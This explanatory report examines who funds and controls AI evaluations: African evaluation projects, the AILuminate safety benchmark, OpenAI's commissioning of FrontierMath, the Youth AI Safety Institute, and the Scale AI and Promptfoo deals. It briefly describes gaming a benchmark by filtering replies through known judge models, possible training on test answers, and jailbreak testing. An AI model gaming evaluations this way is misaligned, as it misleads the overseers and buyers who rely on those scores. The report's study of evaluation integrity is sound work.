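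They applied this framework to twelve African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, chosen from more than 200 candidate sources. Three researchers classified each project separately using public documents, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

In four projects, outsiders controlled the infrastructure and some or all of the design. For example, hospitals in five African countries supplied ultrasound scans for a study whose computing and analysis took place in Spain. The study ran on a single consumer graphics card, so a lack of expensive hardware did not keep the hospitals out. In five more projects, African teams led the design without controlling the infrastructure, although two of these were reviews that ran no models.

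The other three teams led the design and controlled at least some of the infrastructure. Adan and colleagues consider two of them highly independent. Sunbird AI in Uganda paid for about 20 hours of processor time with a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, a US charity. A group of South African universities used its own computers and paid for some extra cloud services.

The third was Lelapa AI, a South African company that trained and tested a language model on eight processors, using free credits from Microsoft. Adan and colleagues rate its infrastructure authority as "partial" because Microsoft could withdraw the credits. They treat a charity's grant as belonging to the evaluator, since the charity cannot take it back at will during the funded period. Grants also run out, but the Hewlett Foundation doesn't sell AI models, so it has less reason than Microsoft to mind a bad result.

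The ratings are not entirely consistent. Adan and colleagues rate the infrastructure authority of AfroBench, a benchmark covering 64 African languages, as "external" rather than partial, even though it relied on credits from Google Cloud and OpenAI. They also emphasise that design authority alone never produced more than partial independence. But this follows largely from their definition of partial independence, which is controlling the design and publication while depending on infrastructure that someone else can withdraw. The study is more useful as a record of how often testers depend on such infrastructure.

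To test whether poverty alone explained the pattern, Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by an international network of government AI safety institutes. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. In the July 2025 exercise, Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and supplied the scoring guides. The reports record no model runs by Canada in any of the exercises either, so national wealth cannot be the whole explanation. The documents do not show whether Canada and Kenya were happy with this division of work.

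Control of the scoring mattered in that exercise because judge models disagreed with human reviewers in 15 to 41 per cent of cases, depending on the judge. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff did not control the judge, though they were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili.

None of the cloud and developer programmes behind the African projects offered long-term access that renewed automatically, and none of the commercial ones made public its rules on what researchers could publish. Google's research credits, for instance, expire at the end of each cycle, and researchers must then compete for them again. Adan and colleagues report no case of a provider withdrawing credits because of a bad result. Lelapa was mainly testing its own model, so Microsoft had little reason to object to its findings. A group that used Azure credits to test Microsoft's models would be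 in a more awkward position when it reapplied.

Adan and colleagues recommend renewable, multi-year access on written terms. They also recommend that participants in joint tests have the right to publish separately. A cloud provider could go further and give its credits to a university or public body to distribute, so that a group whose results embarrassed Microsoft would not have to ask Microsoft for more credits.

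## An industry consortium: the AILuminate safety benchmark

Buyers who distrust a ranking compiled by one seller could turn to AILuminate, a test that competing firms wrote together. It grades the safety of chatbots from Poor to Excellent. MLCommons, the consortium behind it, has a working group on AI risk that has included people from Nvidia, Intel, Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Rivals have good reason to stop one another from tilting a test, but these firms all sell AI or the machines that run it, so a lenient test could suit them all.

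### Who built it

MLCommons grew out of MLPerf, a set of speed tests for AI hardware that began in 2018. It is a 501(c)(6) nonprofit, the US tax category for business leagues, and its board has members from universities and from small and large companies. Its first safety benchmark, released in 2024, had tests for only 7 of 13 planned hazards, and *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* warned readers not to use it to assess the safety of AI systems. AILuminate v1.0 followed in December 2024.

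*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the new version works, has about 100 authors. Five worked at Google, three each at Nvidia, Meta and Intel, and two at the chip maker Qualcomm. Most of the others came from universities, public bodies and small companies, and one worked at the European Commission's AI Office. None listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft or Amazon as an employer. The lead author, Shaona Ghosh, worked at Nvidia. Two of the three chairs were academics. The third, Peter Mattson, worked at Google and was president of MLCommons, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024).

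Anyone could join the working group, which decided by consensus on design questions such as which hazards to cover. MLCommons' contractors handled most business decisions. The AI Verify Foundation, which belongs to a Singapore government agency, helped develop the benchmark.

Sponsors also paid for the work. MLCommons displays their logos on its website, but the technical paper doesn't name them or give any amounts. Sponsors could choose to have their models included in the first results, and the results table doesn't mark which models were included this way.

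### How a chatbot gets its grade

The benchmark covers 12 hazards. Five are physical: violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and weapons that kill indiscriminately. Another five are non-physical: non-violent crimes, defamation, hate, breaches of privacy and breaches of intellectual property. The last two, sexual content and unqualified advice on health, money, law or elections, are "contextual", because they may be harmless in some products.

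MLCommons hired three suppliers to write prompts and randomly drew two sets from those prompts, one for practice and one for official tests. Each set has 12,000 prompts, or 1,000 per hazard. A tenth of the practice set is public, and developers can ask for the rest. The official set is hidden. Some prompts are direct requests for something harmful, while others add a simple excuse, such as a claim to be a safety researcher.

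A panel of judge models then marks each reply as violating the rules or not. MLCommons uses several judges because a single one might favour its own developer's systems. The candidates included models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Nvidia. MLCommons keeps its final choice secret because a developer that knew which models were the judges could use them to filter its system's replies and get a perfect score, even if the system wasn't perfectly safe. Three people labelled each reply in a sample used to train the judges, and the majority vote decided the label.

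The score S is the percentage of replies that violate the rules. MLCommons divides it by the score of a reference system:

S* = S(tested system) / S(reference system)

MLCommons sets the reference score at the second-best score among "accessible" models, meaning fairly open models with fewer than 15 billion weights. The table shows the grades, and its last column assumes, for illustration, that the reference system violates the rules in 2 per cent of its replies, or 240 out of 12,000.

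| Grade | Rule | Violating replies out of 12,000 |
|---|---|---:|
| Excellent | S is 0.1 per cent or less | 0–12 |
| Very Good | S* is 0.5 or less | 13–120 |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 | 121–359 |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 but below 3 | 360–719 |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more | 720 or more |

Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives 300 violating replies. Its score is 2.5 per cent, which is 1.25 times the reference score, so it is graded Good. A year later, better small models have cut the reference score to 1 per cent. The chatbot's score is now 2.5 times the reference, so its grade drops to Fair, although the chatbot hasn't changed.

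MLCommons tuned the judges to miss as few harmful replies as possible, so they wrongly flag many harmless ones. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this has a limited effect on grades because the same judges mark the reference system, but they acknowledge that a model's margin of error can cover more than one grade. The comparison with a reference doesn't help with the top grade, Excellent, which has a fixed limit. A perfectly safe chatbot would miss that grade if the judges wrongly flagged just 13 of 12,000 replies.

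In an appendix, Ghosh and colleagues list more than 50 ways the benchmark could mislead people and which precautions MLCommons has taken. Such openness is unusual and helpful, and the exercise led to a tool for rating other benchmarks, described in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025). But MLCommons was assessing its own benchmark, and the appendix includes a claim that the judges reliably achieve a low rate of false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with the high rate reported elsewhere in the paper.

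### Grading against other models

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes a Good grade as "the minimum acceptable level of safety" given the current state of the art. A chatbot can earn this grade with up to one and a half times as many violating replies as the reference system. The reference comes from models already on the market, so the industry's own products determine what counts as acceptable.

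Two unfinished versions of the benchmark show how lenient the grading can be. MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which tests resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), sets grade cut-offs at harmful-reply rates of 7.7, 23.1 and 46.3 per cent. These imply a reference score of about 15.4 per cent, and a system that gave harmful replies to one prompt in five would be graded Good.

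The cut-offs in MLCommons' *General Purpose Ai Chat Benchmark 0.5 Zh Cn Practice Ensemble*, a draft in Chinese, imply that the reference system failed about 60 per cent of the prompts on weapons. A chatbot that failed 80 per cent would still be rated Good, and one that failed every prompt would be rated Fair, because its failure rate would be only 1.7 times the reference system's. MLCommons describes this version as a work in progress, and false alarms may have inflated the failure rates. But a finished benchmark with the same formula would be just as lenient if its reference models failed this often.

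Grading chatbots against reference models is defensible because nobody knows what rate of harmful replies is low enough for a general chatbot, and a fixed limit that seems strict today may seem lax in two years. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference models to improve and the standard to rise with them. MLCommons also tells buyers that a good grade means a chatbot is relatively safe, not free of risk. But a hospital that needs to know whether any chatbot is safe enough for its patients will learn little from a comparison with other chatbots.

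### What the test leaves out

Each AILuminate test is one prompt and one reply, so the benchmark can't detect harm that builds up over a long conversation, such as a lonely teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot. It also leaves out bias, environmental damage and attacks by experts who adapt to a model's replies. It doesn't measure usefulness, so a chatbot that refused every request would score very well.

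The rules on advice are lenient. A reply about medicine passes if it includes a disclaimer, and MLCommons tells raters not to consider whether the advice is accurate. The hospital's chatbot could tell a patient to take the wrong dose of a drug, add that the patient should consult a doctor, and pass. Checking thousands of medical answers would be expensive, which may fully explain the rule. But the rule also suits developers, because adding a disclaimer is much easier than making a model's medical advice reliable.

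MLCommons plans to widen the benchmark, and has worked with psychiatrists on self-harm and with an Indian group on Hindi prompts. But the first version had no public comment period, a step that Ghosh and colleagues describe as common in global policymaking. People outside the working group had little chance to propose a hazard that its members had overlooked or preferred to avoid.

### Who sees the hidden prompts

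Developers receive only the grades from an official test, not a list of the prompts their models failed. MLCommons doesn't share the judges' training data with anyone, including its members. These restrictions are an improvement on HarmBench, the public test Microsoft uses for its main safety ranking.

The official prompts are hard to keep secret because testing a model such as Claude means sending them to computers run by its developer or a cloud provider. MLCommons warns against recording the prompts or training on them, and it may permanently ban a system whose developer breaks the rules. It also keeps spare prompts. If a model does much worse on these than on the old ones, its developer may have trained on the old ones.

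Ghosh and colleagues don't say which of the paper's authors could see the official prompts or knew the final choice of judges. Knowing either the prompts or the judges would be useful to an author's employer. MLCommons could publish the names and employers of the people with access without revealing any prompts.

### What developers can keep out of the results

Developers can also keep their models out of the results. On its page of French results, MLCommons lists xAI's Grok 3, Tencent's Hunyuan and a version of Nvidia's Nemotron as systems that qualified but are missing because their makers prohibited benchmarking or asked it to omit the results. MLCommons doesn't say which reason applied to which company. Nvidia, one of the three, also employed the lead author of the benchmark's technical paper.

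Private practice tests could make this problem worse. The online practice test uses the secret judges, and MLCommons says it closely approximates the official test. In 2025 MLCommons also announced that it would give developers notice and a practice test before including their systems. A developer that expects a grade of Fair could ask MLCommons to omit its model, while one that expects Very Good would be happy to be included. The published grades would then look better than those of the market as a whole, even if every grade was accurate.

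Outsiders can't easily fill the gap. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit anyone from publishing unofficial results or comparisons with other benchmarks. The ban prevents a company from advertising a flattering test that it ran itself, but it also discourages a university from running the practice prompts on Grok and reporting the results.

### What the results show

The English table in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* has 15 entries:

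| Grade | Systems |
|---|---|
| Excellent | None |
| Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9B, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 3.1 8B, Phi 3.5 Mini, Mistral Large and Ministral 8B with moderation |
| Fair | Mistral Large and Ministral 8B without moderation |
| Poor | OLMo 7B |

This order shows no obvious favouritism. Anthropic had no authors on the paper, but both of its models received a grade of Very Good. Google had more authors than any other developer, yet its flagship, Gemini 1.5 Pro, ranked below Claude and Google's own much smaller Gemma. The grades are too coarse to rule out a slight bias, though.

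The grades are favorable overall. Twelve of the 15 entries got at least a Good, and every company in the table had at least one that did. The only Poor went to OLMo, an older model from a nonprofit. MLCommons included it as a control because its makers had done less to make it safe. All these models date from 2024, so the table is little use to a hospital choosing a chatbot today.

Later versions name fewer models. The 2025 French results cover three systems. Mistral Large with moderation got a Very Good, and Gemma 2 9B and Phi 3.5 Mini each got a Good. In the Chinese draft, MLCommons graded 15 anonymous systems and gave 13 of them at least a Good.

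The jailbreak draft covers 39 systems, which are also anonymous. MLCommons graded each one on ordinary prompts and then under attack. Under attack, 29 systems dropped by one grade, six dropped by two, and four kept the same grade. None scored above Good. MLCommons says its policy for benchmarks still in development is to focus on open-weight models and leave out names. This is reasonable while the method may still contain errors, but it means that readers can't connect the least flattering results to any particular company.

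Other groups have published safety results for named models. *HELM Safety*, from Stanford CRFM, covered 24 models a month before AILuminate appeared. Percy Liang worked on both and chaired the AILuminate effort, so a university had some of the same expertise. But *HELM Safety* relied on existing public benchmarks and did not have to pay for 24,000 new prompts. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI estimated the cost of jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each cost less than $300 to jailbreak, while FAR.AI found no general method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. Buyers can use these results to choose a model, and the developers of the weaker models have a strong reason to fix them.

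### When AMD, Nvidia and VIA walked out

The computer industry had a similar arrangement for testing processors. SYSmark measures how fast a PC runs office, design and other common software. It belongs to BAPCo, a nonprofit consortium of technology companies. In June 2011, AMD, Nvidia and VIA left BAPCo over SYSmark 2012, leaving Intel as the only major maker of PC processors in the group.

*AMD Resigns from BAPCo Over SYSmark 2012 Concerns* (Walton, 2011) described a long dispute over how SYSmark weighted its tasks. AMD argued that the tasks did not represent everyday computing and that the test took too little account of graphics chips, which AMD and Nvidia both made. According to TechSpot, AMD also believed that the test favoured Intel. APH Networks' *Nvidia, Via Technologies Confirm Quitting BAPCo* (2011) reported a similar complaint from VIA's vice president, Richard Brown, that the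 test did not reflect how people used their PCs.

BAPCo replied that SYSmark 2012 fairly reflected the performance users would see when making full use of the programs it included. It denied threatening AMD with expulsion and accused AMD of breaking a confidentiality agreement (CDRinfo's *AMD Will Not Endorse BAPCo's SYSmark 2012 Benchmark, BAPCo Responds*). It also pointed out that AMD had helped develop the test it was now criticising. Each member had one vote, and by BAPCo's account AMD had supported more than 80 per cent of the development milestones.

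Both sides had a case. Office software made little use of graphics chips at the time, so a test of office work could reasonably give them little weight. But a growing number of programs used them, and Intel benefited if the test was slow to reflect that. Buyers could not tell from the score which side was right.

In a 2010 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, Intel had already agreed to attach a notice to performance claims based on benchmarks. The notice warned customers that the software in the tests might have been optimised only for Intel's processors and advised them to consult other tests as well. Intel could still help write benchmarks and advertise the results.

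The resignations helped buyers by making a private argument public. CRN's *AMD to BAPCo* noted that the magazine's test centre had already stopped using SYSmark years earlier, partly for the same reasons. Rival chip makers could also work together when the terms suited them. In 2012, the graphics benchmark group at SPEC, another industry consortium, had a chair from Intel and a vice-chair from Nvidia, and AMD staff held posts in its project groups.

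### Do rivals cancel out each other's bias?

When asked how it avoids conflicts of interest, MLCommons cites its directors' legal duties to the organisation, its open process and its use of several prompt suppliers. It also says that companies have little or no long-term incentive to cheat. The working group's mix of members may also help, because Anthropic and OpenAI would notice if Google tried to bias the test in its own favour.

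Having rivals check each other works well when one member's gain is another's loss. Suppose Google's models did badly on privacy and Anthropic's did well, and someone from Google proposed dropping the 1,000 privacy prompts. Anthropic's staff would have good reason to object, and they would probably notice subtler attempts too. AMD had the same motive to examine SYSmark's weights, because any task that widened Intel's lead could cost AMD sales.

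Even then, a rival needs enough power to win the argument. AMD had a vote at BAPCo but could be outvoted, and its last resort was to leave. MLCommons' consensus rule gives a dissenting member more protection, but a developer with no one in the working group doesn't have that protection.

The defence is much weaker when members want the same thing. If MLCommons had treated Very Good as the minimum acceptable grade, 11 of the 15 English entries would have fallen short, including every model from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Those three companies compete with each other, but all would have had reason to oppose the change. So would the chipmakers Nvidia and Intel, because a hospital that reads that most chatbots are unsafe may put off buying any.

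The members' interests in a strict standard differ. Both of Anthropic's models would still have passed with a tougher minimum, so Anthropic might have gained customers from it. But Anthropic could hardly have imposed it, because the group works by consensus and the members who stood to lose could withhold their agreement. Anthropic would also have suffered if the bad news had put buyers off AI altogether.

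The choice of hazards raises the same difficulty, because no developer gains much from adding one that every model handles badly. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, a university-led team, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested some of the harms that AILuminate leaves out. They ran 48,540 simulated multi-turn conversations with ten models to see how the models affected people's learning, relationships and health. The models avoided undesirable behaviour in only 53.1 per cent of the evaluations. They also differed much more in avoiding harm than in helpfulness, so at least the developers of the best models might have welcomed such a test.

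There is no evidence that MLCommons' members bargained for a low minimum or a convenient list of hazards. Relative grades and short prompts both have ordinary technical explanations, and the paper doesn't record which proposals the group rejected. MLCommons could publish those proposals, the objections to them, and the objectors' employers. It could also let people with no commercial stake decide what counts as acceptable. For example, a panel of doctors might allow a hospital chatbot at most two harmful replies to the 1,000 prompts on self-harm, however badly the reference system did.

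## Tests that developers pay for or buy: FrontierMath, Scale AI and Promptfoo

The companies in MLCommons could at least monitor one another, but FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had one main paying customer. OpenAI commissioned it from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress. OpenAI announced a record score on it in December 2024, before many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems knew that OpenAI had paid for them. Since then, Meta has bought nearly half of Scale AI, a company that ranks models, and OpenAI has bought Promptfoo, which makes tools for attacking models.

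### How OpenAI's role came out

Epoch AI wanted a test that the best models could not already pass. According to its *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, it approached several possible funders before reaching a deal with OpenAI. OpenAI ordered 300 problems and owns them. The price OpenAI paid is not public, but a reader of the forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million to make. More than 60 mathematicians contributed, for roughly $300 to $1,000 a problem.

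Epoch announced the benchmark in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI, because its contract required OpenAI's permission to name the company. Epoch asked for permission before the announcement but received it only around the time OpenAI presented its o3 model on 20 December. That day Epoch added a line to the FrontierMath paper thanking OpenAI for its "support". The public did not learn who owned the problems, or who could see the answers, until January 2025, after the forum post complained about the secrecy.

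The mathematicians had more reason than most to feel misled. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in shared online editors, to prevent leaks. But the company most likely to benefit from a leak had most of the answers. Some contributors probably thought they were helping to warn the world about dangerous AI, and would have declined the job if they had known a developer could use their work to improve its models.

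Epoch has given slightly different accounts of what it could tell contributors. Tamay Besiroglu, then an associate director, wrote under the forum post that the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the funding source. A few days later, Epoch AI stated that the agreement had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts may be true if Epoch could say that the sponsor was an AI company but not name it. Epoch could have told contributors more than it did, and Besiroglu accepted that it should have insisted on openness with them as a condition of the deal.

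### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI was to receive the statements and solutions for 250 problems, but only the statements for the other 50, which made up a hidden test set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results. It needed OpenAI's written permission to give the problems to anyone else, so Google and Anthropic could not practise on them.

OpenAI also agreed not to train its models on the material, but only verbally. Several readers of the forum post urged Epoch to get this in writing. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, although one contributor pointed out that nobody outside OpenAI could easily check whether it had kept the promise.

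A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it, by running each experimental version of a model on the problems and keeping the changes that raise the score. Developers without access would have to wait for Epoch to test a finished model, and would then learn only its score. Nat McAleese of OpenAI said the company had not used FrontierMath data "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all".

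The hidden set would have been a good check on that statement, but it wasn't ready. Although Besiroglu's comment gave the impression that the set already existed, Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote at about the same time that Epoch was still developing it. Glazer believed that OpenAI's score was honest but said Epoch could not vouch for it yet.

### 25 per cent or 10 per cent

OpenAI had announced that o3 could solve 25 per cent of FrontierMath, when the previous best was 2 per cent. In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had just released and got around 10 per cent (Gülen, 2025). There are several innocent explanations for the gap, although it looks damning.

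One possible reason for the gap is the amount of computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had said that the high score came from "aggressive test-time compute settings", and the o3 that went on sale used less computing power. OpenAI may also have used a better scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run code, check its work and try again. The two groups also used different problems. OpenAI tested o3 on 180 problems from November 2024, and Epoch tested it on 290 from February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results had included a second, lower score that matched Epoch's.

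The change in problems cannot explain the whole gap. Ten per cent of 290 is 29 problems. Even if all of them had been among the 180 that OpenAI used, o3 would have scored only 16 per cent on those 180. Most of the difference therefore probably came from the computing power, the scaffold or the version of the model. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* describes a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini, for which OpenAI reported 32 per cent and Epoch measured 11 per cent.

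A later Epoch benchmark suggests how much spending can affect results. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test on 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them with a budget of $300 per problem. When Epoch let it try again with bigger budgets and different set-ups, the total rose to five. All the attempts cost more than $220,000 in total. Epoch published the extra solutions but left them out of the official score, which is sensible because a buyer could not afford to reproduce them.

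So OpenAI's 25 per cent was probably real, but a customer using o3 in April 2025 would have had a much weaker mathematician.

### Do the scores show an unfair advantage?

If OpenAI had trained on the solutions it holds, its models should do better on those problems than on the ones Epoch has withheld. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* made this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems. Tier 4, which OpenAI commissioned later, has research-level problems.

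| Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where Epoch holds them back |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |

The difference in the first row fits the suspicion and the difference in the second is in the opposite direction, but Epoch found neither statistically significant. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, solved eight Tier 4 problems over two runs, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that five of those were in the hidden set.

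These results make wholesale memorising unlikely, but they are much less useful for detecting a mild advantage because the hidden sets are small. With 53 hidden problems in Tiers 1 to 3, chance could plausibly explain any gap below about 15 percentage points. OpenAI also has the statements of those 53 problems, so it could in principle pay mathematicians to solve them.

Ordinary mistakes turned out to be a bigger problem than the conflict of interest, which had received most of the attention. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later Epoch released a second version that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the original 350 (the changes are listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). Errors on this scale could distort every company's scores. Secrecy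 may have made them harder to find, since mathematicians outside the project could not look through the problems.

### What Epoch changed

In June 2025 Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, admitted that OpenAI's sole access had "diminished confidence" in its models' FrontierMath results. He also wrote, in Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), that the group had disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who explicitly asked about it. He promised that Epoch would own its future benchmarks, offer AI companies equal access and name its funders from the start.

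Epoch has largely followed through. It is the sole owner of FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems. It launched the collection in full in July 2026 after a pilot with a grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. Each problem comes with a verifier, a program that checks proposed solutions, and anyone can buy access to the verifiers. But at the launch, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* named OpenAI as the only buyer so far. Equal terms are an improvement, but they do little to reduce a tester's dependence on one customer if nobody else wants to buy access.

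With the Erdős problems, Epoch went further and published the questions and all of its code. No one knew the answers in August 2026, so no developer could have bought them. This approach works well for mathematics but would suit many safety tests poorly, because a public list of requests for help with a biological weapon would itself be dangerous.

The original benchmark, with 338 problems, is still in use, and its results page now discloses that OpenAI paid for it and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch has other interests to declare. It invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares (Epoch AI, *Our Funding*). It also sells access to a benchmark of its own, and in the autumn it began publishing reviews of the quality of AI benchmarks, which Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief*.

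### From mathematics to safety

FrontierMath measures ability, and OpenAI wanted a high score. But a developer would want a low score on a test of whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and control over the test settings could help it get one. If the model scored 25 per cent with plenty of computing power and 10 per cent without it, the developer would be tempted to publish the 10 per cent result, although a determined criminal might be able to get closer to 25.

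Seeing the questions early would also help a developer. It could train its model to refuse those 300 requests, but the model might still answer the next 300 that a biologist thought of. A small hidden set like Epoch's might not reveal this.

Late disclosure could also do more lasting damage. Few people can write a good test of dangerous biology, and many of them would do it because they are worried about AI. If they learned afterwards that a developer had owned their questions all along, they might well refuse to write more.

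### The Youth AI Safety Institute

Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit best known for advising parents on which films and games suit their children, avoided that mistake by naming the funders of its Youth AI Safety Institute the day it launched the institute in May 2026. They included Anthropic, the image-sharing site Pinterest, the OpenAI Foundation (the nonprofit that controls OpenAI), the Walton Family Foundation and several financiers. The institute has a budget of $20 million a year.

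Common Sense Media (2026) says the Institute will set safety standards for the AI that children use, test popular products against them and publish the results. It will also write open-source tests that developers can run on their own models. Human experts currently carry out its risk assessments by posing as young users and talking to a product over many turns, to look for harms that develop gradually and that AILuminate's single prompts miss. According to Common Sense Media's *Making AI safety evaluations smarter*, the Institute intends to turn this work into repeatable tests, and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center will help it find out which methods are reliable.

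As safeguards, the Institute says that it alone decides on its standards, research and evaluations, that it has full editorial control over what it publishes, and that current employees and affiliates of its funders and partners cannot sit on its board of advisers. The rule still allows people from the rest of the technology industry, such as John Giannandrea, who used to run AI at Apple and search at Google. Common Sense Media's web page *We're crash-testing AI* also states plainly that some of the funders make products the Institute tests.

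Geoffrey Fowler, a former *Washington Post* columnist who now works for the Institute, said the AI companies would have no say over what it publishes. He noted that Jeff Bezos's ownership of the *Post* had never softened his criticism of Amazon. Critics, including the technology blogger John Gruber (2026), have been sceptical. Fowler's record is some evidence of his character, but the Institute will have to resist pressure as an organisation, including after he has left.

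Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute*, put the same concern to Bruce Reed, who leads Common Sense Media's AI work. Reed replied that the companies it rates "yell" at it all the time and that parents are its real audience. He would be happy for government to do the testing, but thought that government would find it hard and that the current administration did not want to do it. This is the argument from scarcity again, but money is scarce here more than skill, since child psychiatrists and patient testers do not need to work for an AI company.

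The ratings so far support Reed. Before the Institute opened, Common Sense Media had called ChatGPT-5 "high risk" and Claude "moderate risk". It gave its worst rating, "unacceptable", to Grok, whose maker is not a listed funder. But Google isn't a listed funder either, and the version of Gemini for schools got the same rating as ChatGPT. More recently, Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute concluded that ChatGPT's teen mode fails to live up to OpenAI's promises. It put that finding on its front page, which an organisation afraid of its funders would be unlikely to do.

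Common Sense's political work raises another objection. In January 2026 Common Sense Media and OpenAI agreed to merge their competing California ballot proposals on children's AI safety and support the combined measure together (Common Sense Media, 2026). LAist reported that child-safety advocates complained that Common Sense had negotiated with OpenAI alone and left out groups it had previously worked with. Common Sense replied that the measure would be the strongest law of its kind in the country. Reed says the Institute will stay out of advocacy, while its parent organisation continues to lobby. But the two share management, and a harsh report on ChatGPT could be awkward during such a negotiation.

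The Institute could answer some of these worries by publishing the size of each grant, which its list of funders leaves out. It could carry on without its three industry-related funders if they supplied 10 per cent of its budget between them, but if they supplied 60 per cent, most of its staff might lose their jobs after a run of bad reviews. The *Independence and Transparency Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator that works with the Institute, sets a useful example. Transluce discloses that 32 per cent of its 2025 revenue came from the personal wealth of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from that of OpenAI employees.

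The Institute compares itself to the organisations that crash-test cars. In the United States, those are a government agency and an institute funded by insurance companies. Insurers save money when cars are safer, so their interests match drivers' interests much more closely than a chatbot company's interests match those of parents.

### Meta and Scale AI

An ownership stake in a test builder can last indefinitely, unlike a grant. Scale AI became known for hiring people to label data and write examples for training AI models. It also ran the SEAL leaderboards, which ranked models using private questions. In February 2025, Scale announced that the US government's AI Safety Institute had chosen it as its first outside evaluator. Under the arrangement, developers could have Scale test their models and share the results with the government.

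Four months later Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale, which ranked Meta's models against competitors' models. The shares carried no votes, but Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new superintelligence team and kept a seat on Scale's board.

After the deal, Google, reportedly Scale's largest customer, quickly made plans to take its business elsewhere. It had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. OpenAI confirmed that it was also winding down its work with Scale, but it had started before the deal. In July Scale cut about 200 jobs, or 14 per cent of its staff.

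Scale insisted that it was still independent and would protect its customers' data, but Google's caution was understandable. A developer that orders 10,000 examples of legal reasoning, for instance, shows its supplier what its next model is supposed to be good at, and that information would have been useful to Meta.

None of this shows that Scale's rankings favoured Meta. The threat of losing customers who were worried about their secrets gave Scale a strong reason to keep those secrets safe. It gave Scale less reason to keep the rankings fair, because readers of a free leaderboard have no contract to cancel.

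### OpenAI and Promptfoo

OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would buy all of Promptfoo. It did not reveal the price, but investors had valued the start-up at about $86 million the previous summer. Promptfoo's program attacks chatbots and AI agents much as garak does. The company said more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies used its products. OpenAI planned to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents.

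Promptfoo remains open source under the MIT licence. As with garak, outsiders can check the code for changes that favour its owner, and OpenAI cannot take back the versions people have already downloaded.

But the licence doesn't oblige OpenAI to keep improving the free version, which could fall behind new attacks if OpenAI moved its best engineers to the paid product. The licence also doesn't cover what customers store on Promptfoo's own servers. Anthropic has used the program. A rival that runs the free code on its own computers faces little risk, but one that keeps its test results with Promptfoo would be trusting OpenAI with a list of its models' weaknesses. Nvidia could similarly see private test data if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face.

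### What the payer gets for its money

The four forms of payment give the payer different powers:

| Form | Example | What the payer can see | What it can delay | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | OpenAI and FrontierMath | Most questions and answers | News of its own role | Who else may have the questions |
| Grant | Anthropic and the Youth AI Safety Institute | Unclear, since the stated terms cover only editorial control | Its next payment | The budget, by not renewing |
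| Minority stake | Meta and Scale AI | The accounts, and more if the contract allows | Little without votes | The leadership, here by hiring the chief executive |
| Full purchase | OpenAI and Promptfoo | Whatever the company holds, within its promises to customers | Any new release | The tests, prices and staff |

The size of a payment is a poor guide to how much control it buys. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI and got no voting rights. OpenAI's contract for FrontierMath was probably thousands of times smaller, but it gave OpenAI most of the answers and a veto over when its involvement was made public.

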